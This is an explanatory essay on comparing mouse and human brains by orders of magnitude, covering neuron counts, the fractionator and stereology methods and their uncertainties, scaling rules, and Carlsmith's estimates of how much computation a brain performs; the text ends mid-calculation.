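# Orders of magnitude in brains and machines, and what the gap between mice and humans says about possible intelligence

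## What is being compared when minds are said to differ by orders of magnitude?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The mouse brain has about 71 million, according to Herculano-Houzel's *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the human brain, with roughly 1,200 times as many neurons, is about three orders of magnitude larger by this measure. Researchers make similar comparisons among other animals, and between brains and artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

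Some writers reason that if people have about a thousand times as many neurons as mice, a further thousandfold increase, in a larger brain or in a machine, might produce a mind as far above people as people are above mice. This argument infers a difference in ability from a difference in the number of cells, which is a different kind of quantity.

### Orders of magnitude and logarithmic scales

Three orders of magnitude are 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. Fractions of an order are possible too: a factor of two is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a factor of three is about 0.5. In general, the number of orders of magnitude between two values is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. For human and mouse neurons the calculation is

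log₁₀(86.06 billion ÷ 70.89 million) = log₁₀(1,214) ≈ 3.08.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on a ruler, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A city of 100,000 people therefore lies exactly halfway between a village of 1,000 and a metropolis of 10 million. On an ordinary scale one metre long, with zero at one end and the metropolis at the other, the city would be one centimetre from zero and the village a tenth of a millimetre.

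The choice of scale can change which of two things looks nearer to a third. A macaque monkey's brain has 6.38 billion neurons, 90 times as many as a mouse's, while a human's has only about 13 times as many as the macaque's. By ratio, then, the macaque is closer to the human. By subtraction, it is much closer to the mouse, with about 6.3 billion more neurons than the mouse and nearly 80 billion fewer than the human.

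Whether differences or ratios are more useful depends on the question. Differences matter for energy, because an animal has to get the calories its brain uses from food. Herculano-Houzel compared six species of rodents and primates and found that average glucose consumption per neuron varied by only about 40%, although the number of neurons varied more than a thousandfold. The energy a brain needs therefore rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. She estimates that a mouse brain uses 0.4 kilocalories a day, a macaque brain 38 and a human brain 516. These findings don't show whether ability also rises in proportion to the number of neurons, by a fixed amount each time that number doubles, or in some other way.

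### Neurons, synapses and the parts of the brain

A typical neuron has a long tail, the axon, which branches at its end. The tips of the branches form synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, put the number of synapses in the human brain at 180 to 320 trillion, or between 2,000 and 4,000 per neuron.

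Neurons are spread very unevenly through the brain. The cerebral cortex, the outer sheet of the forebrain in mammals, plays a large part in perception, planning and language. It is part of a wider region, the pallium, which has a counterpart in birds. Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*, a blog post on bird brains, contrasts the layers of the mammalian cortex with the unlayered clusters of neurons in birds. Birds therefore have no cortex in the mammalian sense, but researchers can compare their pallium with it.

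The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helps coordinate movement and also exchanges signals with the cortex in other kinds of task. Its neurons are mostly tiny and densely packed. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) gives about 69 billion neurons for the human cerebellum, 16 billion for the cortex and 0.69 billion for the rest of the brain. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the cortex holds 19% of the brain's neurons but makes up 82% of its mass, while the cerebellum makes up about 10% of the mass.

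In most of the mammals whose neurons researchers have counted, the cerebellum has about four neurons for every one in the cortex, according to a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Elephants are an exception. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, examined the brain of one African elephant and found 257 billion neurons, three times the human number. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, and the cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number. Which species ranks higher therefore depends on which neurons are counted. A similar problem arises in comparisons with computers, and *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) stresses that the brain is a collection of specialised parts with different architectures.

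Rounded neuron counts for six animals, from a roundworm to a human, cover more than eight orders of magnitude. The mouse, macaque and human figures come from Herculano-Houzel. The honeybee figure comes from the review *Arthropod spatial cognition* and is for a worker bee; drones have somewhat more. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives an estimate of 28 billion neurons for the whole chimpanzee brain. The chimpanzee cortical figure is based on a single animal. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) estimated 3.7 billion neurons on one side of its cortex in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, and doubling that gives 7.4 billion.

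| Animal | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex | Base-10 logarithm of whole-brain count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 (entire nervous system) | no cortex | 2.5 |
| Honeybee (worker) | 810,000 | no cortex | 5.9 |
| Mouse | 71 million | 13 million | 7.9 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 9.8 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 7.4 billion | 10.4 |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 10.9 |

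Laboratories estimate all of these numbers except the roundworm's by scaling up from tissue samples. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human total could lie anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. With the mouse at 71 million, the human–mouse ratio would be between about 860 and 1,400, which is still about three orders of magnitude even if the 86 billion figure is wrong.

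Writers can make chimpanzees look close to humans or far from them by choosing whether to compare neuron counts by ratio or by difference. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which is half an order of magnitude, so 2.6 of the roughly 3.1 orders of magnitude between mouse and human lie between the mouse and the chimpanzee. But the human brain has 86 billion neurons, 58 billion more than the chimpanzee's.

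### Size, computation and ability

A claim that one mind is a thousand times greater than another can refer to the size of the brain or model, the computation it performs, or what it can do.

The size of a brain can mean its mass, its number of neurons or its number of synapses. The size of an AI model usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. These are set during training, when a computer runs the model on a great many examples and changes the parameters little by little to improve the results. People often compare a parameter with a synapse because both help determine how strongly one unit in a network affects another, although a synapse is a living structure with its own chemistry and a parameter is a single number.

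The size of the gap between two brains depends on what is measured. A human brain of 1,509 grams has about 3,600 times the mass of a mouse brain of 0.416 grams, but only 1,200 times the neurons, because the mouse has three times as many neurons in each milligram of tissue. The relation between mass and neurons also varies across groups of animals. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, a tenfold increase in neurons goes with a brain 35 times heavier among rodents but only 11 times heavier among primates. *In the Light of Evolution* cites a few studies suggesting that the density of synapses in brain tissue is constant across species. If so, the number of synapses follows brain mass, and the mouse–human gap in synapses would be nearer 3,600 than 1,200. This is a rough inference from thin evidence, but it matters for comparisons of brains and models that match synapses to parameters.

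Computation is the work that a brain or machine does. In AI, it is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Training compute is the total number that computers perform to train a model. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. A rate can't be larger or smaller than a total, just as a car's speed can't be larger or smaller than the distance it has driven.

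Researchers estimate a brain's computation by how many operations a computer would need to do equivalent work, since brains do not literally perform floating-point operations. These estimates depend heavily on how much of the neuron's detail matters. The review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* cites a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second for the human brain. This thousandfold uncertainty about the human brain's computation is about as large as the difference in neuron count between a mouse and a human.

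Systems of the same size can perform different amounts of computation. An AI model performs more operations per second on a faster computer, even though its parameters are the same. In brains, neurons can differ in how often they fire, or send an electrical pulse. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* suggests that neurons in larger brains can fire less often because each signal has more possible paths and so carries more information. So a brain with 1,200 times as many neurons does not necessarily perform 1,200 times as much computation.

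Ratios of size or computation are meaningful because both quantities have units and a natural zero. A brain could in principle have zero neurons, and a computer can perform zero operations. A human brain has about 3,600 times the mass of a mouse brain, whether they are weighed in grams or ounces.

Ability, the third quantity, has neither a unit nor a natural zero. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales also set their zeros by convention, so a day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Similarly, someone with an IQ score of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone with 70, because IQ scores show where a person stands among other people, with 15 points to a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread).

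Test scores depend on which questions the tester chose. Suppose one animal solves 10 problems out of 30 and another solves 20. The second looks twice as able. If the tester adds 30 easy problems that both can solve, the scores become 40 and 50, and the second animal is ahead by only a quarter. If the tester instead adds 30 problems that only the second can solve, the scores become 10 and 50, a factor of five. The animals are the same in each case, and there is no fact about which test is right.

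We can compare performance on some tasks as a ratio, by counting the items an animal remembers or the seconds it takes to find food. But these ratios vary from task to task, and they don't work when one side scores zero. Mice prove no theorems, so the difference between humans and mice in proving theorems, though real and probably important, can't be expressed in orders of magnitude.

There may also be no single scale of ability. Scientific American calls intelligence hard to measure and even to define, though it judges humans the most intelligent animals by most metrics. It also notes that honeybees can navigate mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do, with a tiny fraction of the neurons. The review *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* rejects describing large-brained primates, including humans, as uniformly "more intelligent" than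 other mammals. One can still hold that humans are far ahead of mice in mathematics, language or long-term planning, but that claim needs evidence about those specific abilities.

Still, people easily start using the vocabulary of size to describe ability. *A model of intelligence* (2018), a Thinking Complete post labelled as very speculative, uses the phrase "orders of magnitude" to describe the superiority of the human capacity for higher thought. The phrase is harmless if it just means "very much greater", but it can't be a measurement without a unit of higher thought, which nobody has.

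Herculano-Houzel regards the absolute number of neurons as an important basis of cognitive ability. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, but she points out that this does not imply that either cognitive advantage is threefold, and she calls such advantages "difficult to quantify". She expects ability to grow faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and thinks it may jump at certain thresholds. Tripling the number of neurons in an already large brain could then matter much more than tripling it in a small one.

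## How are neurons counted, and how far can the counts be trusted?

No one can count 86 billion neurons one at a time, so researchers count the cells in a small sample and multiply to estimate the total. According to Goriely, published figures for the human brain ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981, before writers settled around 1991 on 100 billion, a round number with no clear study behind it.

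Most modern counts come from two methods, the isotropic fractionator and stereology. Their results roughly agree for some brains but differ by a factor of four for the cortex of the minke whale.

### The isotropic fractionator

The density of neurons varies so much within a brain that a sample from one spot is a poor guide to the rest. Herculano-Houzel and Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator in 2005 to get round this. They turned the tissue into a liquid in which every drop has about the same make-up, which is what "isotropic" refers to here. The figure of 86 billion comes from Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells*, who used the method as follows:

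1. They hardened each brain in a chemical fixative, separated the cortex and the cerebellum from the rest, and cut each region into smaller pieces.
2. They ground the pieces in glass tubes with a detergent, which broke the cells open but left their nuclei (the compartments that hold the DNA) intact.
3. They added a dye that binds to DNA and glows under a fluorescence microscope, and shook the liquid until the nuclei had spread evenly through it.
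4. They counted the glowing nuclei in small samples of known volume. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so multiplying the nuclei per millilitre by the total volume gave the number of cells.
5. To find out how many of the cells were neurons, they applied an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei for it. Nuclei without NeuN belong mainly to blood vessels and to glia, the cells that support neurons.
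6. They multiplied the number of cells by the share that carried NeuN, and added up the pieces.

In short,

neurons = nuclei per millilitre × millilitres of liquid × share of nuclei with NeuN.

If the samples average a million nuclei per millilitre and there are 500 millilitres of liquid, the liquid holds 500 million nuclei. If 30% of those carry NeuN, the tissue had 150 million neurons. The team needed four to six weeks for a whole human brain.

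The weakest step is the fifth. Some kinds of neuron carry no detectable NeuN, including the Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, but these omissions are probably small. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives 28 million Purkinje cells for the human cerebellum, or 0.04% of the 69 billion neurons counted there with the fractionator. It would be worse if the antibody failed on neurons that it normally marks. Azevedo and colleagues kept their brains in fixative for less than 48 hours because this is necessary for the antibody to recognise NeuN. Neurons that the antibody fails to mark are counted as non-neuronal cells, and counting more samples doesn't correct this error.

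The method also destroys the tissue, so nobody can find out afterwards which layer of the cortex the neurons came from. The results for each region also depend on where the dissector cut. The method is quite repeatable, though. *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers* (Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which three experimenters got consistent results on mouse brains. It also cites other laboratories' checks of the method against stereology and DNA measurements.

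### Stereology

Stereology counts cells in slices of intact tissue. Researchers cut the brain into thin slices, pick slices at regular intervals, and place small counting frames at regular positions on each chosen slice. They count the cells inside the frames, through a known part of the slice's thickness, then divide the count by the fraction of the tissue they examined to estimate the total.

Walløe and colleagues give the figures for four human brains. In one of them they counted 325 neurons, after sampling one slice in 200, one part in 50,000 of the area of those slices, and 38% of the thickness:

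325 ÷ (0.005 × 0.00002 × 0.38) ≈ 8.6 billion.

Doubling the estimate for one hemisphere gives the reported total of 17 billion neurons. Each neuron seen under the microscope therefore stood for about 50 million in the brain.

Multiplying by such large numbers is valid if the frames are a fair sample, but any bias in where they fall is multiplied too. Another version of stereology multiplies the measured density of cells by the volume of the region, which gives wrong totals if researchers don't correct for tissue shrinkage during preparation. An advantage of stereology is that it preserves the anatomy, and researchers can reuse the same brain in later studies.

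The four brains averaged 19 billion neurons outside the cerebellum and brainstem, close to the 17 billion that Azevedo and colleagues found outside the cerebellum. Walløe and colleagues accept that the fractionator can give reliable totals if the staining identifies cells correctly.

Counts from larger samples agree less well. A stereological study of 94 Danes found between 14.7 and 32 billion neurons in the cortex, with averages of 23 billion for men and 19 billion for women. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues used the fractionator on 43 Brazilians and got an average of 10.2 billion. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists their individual counts as 7.2 to 14.4 billion, so the highest Brazilian count was below the lowest Danish one. The Brazilian study left out the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, but this can explain only a little of the difference,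 because the earlier fractionator study included that lobe and still found only 12.4 billion neurons in the grey matter. In the cerebellum, stereology gives 109 billion for granule cells alone, which are small and abundant, while the fractionator gives 69 billion for neurons of all kinds.

### The mouse count and the human count

The usual figure for the mouse, about 71 million neurons, comes from a 2006 study in which Herculano-Houzel, Mota and Lent applied the fractionator to six rodent species. Later counts by the same method are lower. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) examined 19 male mice born in the same week and found an average of 47.5 million neurons and a maximum of 63.6 million. Both figures exclude the olfactory bulbs, which process smell and held another 2.8 million neurons on average.

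*The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* reports 50.5 million neurons in a different laboratory strain from the Swiss mice used for the older count, and suggests that the number may vary by strain. But the 19 mice in the 2015 study were also Swiss, so strain can't be the whole explanation. The mouse figure may be as uncertain as the human one, though it has been disputed much less.

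The human figure comes from the brains of four Brazilian men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died without dementia or neurological disease. The brains averaged 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Azevedo and colleagues published only the average, the standard deviation and the extremes, but Goriely worked out the four counts from these: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion.

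Goriely's objection is that four brains can't fix the average for all men very precisely. The standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval:

sample average ± t × s ÷ √n.

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of brains, and t is a multiplier from statistical tables that grows as the sample shrinks. For four brains t is 3.182, so the interval is

86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 ÷ √4 = 86.1 ± 12.9,

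or roughly 73 to 99 billion. If neuron counts follow a normal distribution, intervals calculated in this way will contain the true average 95% of the time. The interval concerns the average man, and individual men may fall outside it.

A later study from Lent's laboratory used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67.3 billion, with a standard deviation of 4.6 billion. The formula gives 67.3 ± 5.7 billion for this sample, and Goriely states the range as 61 to 73 billion. This interval barely touches the one for the earlier sample. A simple average of all nine brains is 76 billion, but the two samples differ so much that it's hard to know what that average represents.

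Goriely finds none of the possible reasons convincing. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against the men's 1,509, and scaling their count up in proportion would bring it to about 79 billion. But among the women, the lightest brain (1,014 grams) had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63 billion. Sex and age also seem unlikely to explain the difference. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found almost the same number of cortical neurons in men and women (10.3 and 10.0 billion) and no loss with age, although their sample had only 11 women. Differences in dissection or handling between the two studies remain a real possibility.

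Lent, a co-author of the 2009 study, defended the original figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Lent stresses that post-mortem research on human brains is hard and that the counts depend heavily on markers that identify every cell of one type and no others, and also recommends using the estimates with caution. The practical difficulties justify the small samples, but they don't narrow the interval. The figure of 86 billion is best read as the middle of a wide range for men, and it may be too high for people in general.

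### What the uncertainty does to the mouse–human gap

The gap in neurons stays near three orders of magnitude across Goriely's whole range for humans, and the lower mouse count makes it somewhat larger:

| Human neurons | Ratio if a mouse has 71 million | Ratio if a mouse has 47.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 61 billion | 860 (2.9 orders of magnitude) | 1,280 (3.1) |
| 86 billion | 1,210 (3.1) | 1,810 (3.3) |
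| 99 billion | 1,400 (3.1) | 2,080 (3.3) |

Older stereological counts don't change the human-to-mouse ratio much. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that these counts implied a human total of 75 to 125 billion neurons, and even 125 billion is only about 1,760 times the mouse's 71 million. "About a thousand times as many neurons" is therefore safe as a rough estimate, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish 900 from 2,000.

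The same error matters much more when comparing species with similar neuron counts. Replacing 86 billion with 61 billion lowers the human count by 0.15 orders of magnitude, which is about a twentieth of the gap between humans and mice but nearly a third of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. If chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons, humans have between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many, before allowing for any error in the chimpanzee count.

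The comparison is even less certain for the cortex. If chimpanzees have 7.4 billion cortical neurons, humans have 1.4 times as many using the Brazilian average of 10.2 billion, 2.2 times as many using the usual figure of 16 billion, and 2.8 times as many using the 21 billion that Pittella gives as the Danish average. An argument that depends on humans having twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees is therefore weak.

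### The minke whale

The methods disagree most sharply about whales. In 2007 Eriksen and Pakkenberg used stereology to estimate that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, not far below the human figure. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the fractionator to the same species and found 3.2 billion.

The researchers used the right half of the brain of one adult male, which they obtained during the Icelandic whaling season. They divided its cortex into 148 blocks, processed each separately, and doubled the result. The whole brain weighed 2.7 kilograms and had 57 billion neurons, but 54 billion were in the cerebellum.

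One whale is a very small sample, but individual variation is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, since Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect members of a species to vary by 20% to 50%. The two studies disagree only about neurons, and their counts of other cells are fairly close. The fractionator count was 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex, about a third of which would belong to blood vessels. That leaves about 89 billion, compared with the 98 billion glia that Eriksen and Pakkenberg reported.

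The lower count also fits the whale's relatives on land, the hoofed mammals. The team used fractionator counts of those animals to derive a formula that predicts 2.9 billion cortical neurons for a brain as heavy as the minke's. Pigs provide a check on whether the fractionator undercounts neurons in this whole branch of mammals. The formula predicts about 480 million cortical neurons for a pig with a 134-gram brain, and Walløe and colleagues list a stereological count of 430 million for such a pig. The two methods therefore give similar results for pigs, although they disagree for whales.

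The reason stereology gave such a high number is less clear. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, probably less than one per counting frame. But Walløe and colleagues also averaged about half a neuron per frame in their human brains, and their result was close to the fractionator's. Sparse sampling by itself should make some estimates too high and others too low. Sampling unusually dense parts of the cortex wouldn't be enough to explain the high number either. The densest block in the 2025 study had 4,510 neurons per milligram, and if all of the whale's cortical grey matter were that dense, it would contain only 5.1 billion neurons.

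The fractionator count may also have a weakness, because the whale's brain spent 72 hours in fixative. That is longer than the 48-hour limit that Azevedo and colleagues considered critical for NeuN staining, though they used a different antibody. Still, the same procedure found the expected number of neurons in the whale's cerebellum, which would be surprising if the stain had failed. The figure of 3.2 billion is the better supported of the two, but counting a second whale by both methods would be very useful.

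Estimates for the pilot whale disagree even more. A stereological study estimated that its cortex has more than 37 billion neurons, over twice the human number, whereas the formula from hoofed mammals predicts about 3 billion. These figures differ by more than an order of magnitude, and humans have fewer cortical neurons than pilot whales by the first but more by the second. People often cite this comparison in arguments about whale intelligence. The minke result makes 37 billion hard to believe, but 3 billion is a prediction from brain mass rather than a count.

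### How brain mass grows with the number of neurons

Predictions of this kind rely on neuronal scaling rules, formulas that relate the mass of a brain to its number of neurons across a group of species. The usual form is

mass = constant × (number of neurons)ᵇ.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give the exponent b as 1.13 for primates and 1.29 for other mammals, so a tenfold increase in neurons goes with a brain 13 times heavier among primates and nearly 20 times heavier among other mammals. If b were 1, the brain would be 10 times heavier.

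The exponents differ because of neuron size. In most groups of mammals, species with more neurons also have larger ones, counting all their branches, so each milligram of tissue holds fewer. In primates, neurons stay about the same size. The general pattern is steep in rodents. From the mouse to the capybara, a rodent that can weigh more than 40 kilograms, the number of neurons rises 22-fold while brain mass rises nearly 200-fold, according to *Comparative cellular composition of the brains of six rodent species*, an entry in the BioNumbers database. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that rodents share their rule with hoofed mammals and the elephant's group, even though rodents are more closely related to primates, which suggests that the rule changed in primates.

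With these rules we can work out what a brain with the human number of neurons would weigh if it followed the pattern of other mammals. Using natural logarithms (ln) and grams, the rule for non-primates is

ln(mass) = 1.291 × ln(neurons) − 23.795.

The natural logarithm of 86.06 billion is 25.18, so ln(mass) is 8.71 and the mass is about 6,100 grams. The primate rule is

ln(mass) = 1.130 × ln(neurons) − 21.061,

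which gives about 1,600 grams. The four men's brains averaged 1,509 grams, so the human brain is about as heavy as a primate brain with that many neurons should be, and about a quarter of the weight of its non-primate equivalent. Running the non-primate rule backwards, a brain of 1,509 grams would have only about 29 billion neurons.

The figure of 6.1 kilograms is very rough. Using an earlier rule based only on rodents, Azevedo and colleagues calculated that a brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kilograms and belong to an animal of 109 tonnes. The African elephant, by contrast, has a much lighter brain than the non-primate rule predicts for its 257 billion neurons: between 4 and 5 kilograms instead of 25, because nearly all of those neurons are the small, tightly packed ones of the cerebellum. Goriely also objects to building scaling laws on counts from so few individuals.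 Small samples matter little when a rule describes species that differ a thousandfold, but a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the prediction when the rule is extended beyond the animals used to derive it.

The contrast between primates and other mammals is greater in the cortex, where mass grows as the number of neurons raised to the power 1.58 in non-primates and 1.09 in primates. By another long extrapolation, a non-primate cortex with the human's 16 billion neurons would weigh about 19 kilograms. A giraffe and a rhesus monkey each have about 1.7 billion neurons in the cortex, but the giraffe's brain weighs about 700 grams and the monkey's 93.

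## How much computation do a mouse brain and a human brain do?

Humans have 1,200 times as many neurons as mice, but their brains may not do 1,200 times as much computation, because neurons differ greatly in how much work they do, even within one brain. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) traced inhibitory neurons, which make the cells they contact less likely to fire, in a small piece of mouse visual cortex. One had 99 output synapses and another had 14,019.

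Firing rates vary widely too. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the usual range in living animals is from once every 100 seconds to 10 times a second. Neurons also process signals in their dendrites, the branches where they receive most of their input. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce their own spikes (brief electrical pulses), although simple models treat them as wires leading to the cell body.

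Conduction speed limits how quickly distant regions of a brain can respond to each other, though it doesn't change how many operations the brain performs each second. Thin axons without insulation carry signals at about a metre per second or less, while thick insulated ones can reach about 100 metres per second. At one metre per second, a signal takes a tenth of a second to cross ten centimetres of human brain and a hundredth of a second to cross a mouse brain, which is about a centimetre wide.

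### Carlsmith's four methods

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the human brain can, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts.

The computation needed to copy the brain's way of working would be enough to match the brain, but a computer might manage with less. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. That many bricks would be enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

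The report considers four methods. The mechanistic method, which Carlsmith relies on most, adds up the operations needed to model the signals between brain cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. It gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye, with about 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and existing programs may not do everything the retina does.

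The limit method uses physics to set a maximum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, could therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than this. Carlsmith cites a slightly higher limit of 1.6 × 10²² from Anders Sandberg, who used a smaller figure for the energy per bit. The brain may perform far fewer operations than either limit allows.

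The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated how many messages per second pass between the brain's neurons, then converted this to FLOP/s using the ratio of messages to FLOP in a few computers. The result was about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this method closely and discussed it only briefly.

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks, and sees a less than 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These are personal judgements, and neuroscientists have not reached a consensus.

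### From synapses to operations per second

The core of the mechanistic estimate is one multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse. The ends of the range are then

- low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

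The low and high estimates differ by four orders of magnitude. One comes from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the computation done at each synapse. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10¹⁵.

The firing rate is lower than in many older estimates, which assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate mainly because the brain's energy supply is limited. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the human cortex have enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes per second on average. At 1.8 spikes per second they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 more than the whole body.

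The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one published estimate puts the computation needed to model this at 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for processes that the simple model omits.

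A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The cost depends on how realistic the model is, as Carlsmith's examples show, with the brain's neurons rounded to 100 billion:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which imitates many firing patterns with two equations | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
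| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Artificial network trained to imitate one detailed cortical neuron | 20 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model has more detail than the brain's tasks require, and uses it as the high end for firing decisions. He adds another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse for learning, which changes the strength of synapses. Even if synapses, firing decisions and learning each needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total would be 3 × 10¹⁷, only about half an order of magnitude above the top of the range.

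### What could raise or lower the estimate

The network in the last row of the table is the best reason to think the true figure could be much higher. Beniaguev and colleagues built it in 2020 to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed seven layers of artificial units. When they removed one type of receptor from the model neuron's dendrites, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Dendrites may therefore do a lot of computation that simpler models leave out.

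Carlsmith considers this suggestive but not strong evidence. A smaller network might work just as well, and the brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Predicting a system can also take much more computation than the system can usefully perform, as with hurricanes, which forecasters need supercomputers to predict. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing the idea more directly by teaching a living neuron a task that such a network can learn, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be much stronger evidence that single neurons can do this much computation.

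There is also an argument that dendrites add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites uses 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more to decide how to respond, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each branch uses 100 FLOP to add up its inputs and 10 to respond, and the cell body uses another 20 to combine the results. The total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more, though the neuron can now do more complicated things. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more branching points than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises only about elevenfold.

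The argument is weaker if the branches need updating a thousand times a second while synapses need computation only when a spike arrives. A few hundred branches could then multiply the computation required by a hundred or more. Synapses would also need more computation if a model had to update them continuously. At a thousand updates a second, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

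The numbers could also be lower. If the brain relies more on average firing rates than on individual spikes, a model of it could do less computation. Recordings may overstate activity because active neurons are easier to find. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Efficient software also might not need to imitate neurons at all. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger than those for higher ones.

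All of these estimates assume that neuroscientists know roughly which details matter, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Researchers have had a map of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but in 2020 they still had no simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

A later estimate comes from the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author suggests that about 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized artificial network, or roughly one processor per copy. High-end processors of that period performed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is in the middle of Carlsmith's range. The estimate isn't independent confirmation, though, because it also treats the brain as a network of simple units.

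### Scaling the estimate to a mouse

The simplest way to estimate the mouse brain's computation is to divide the human figure by the ratio of neurons:

10¹⁵ ÷ 1,214 ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s,

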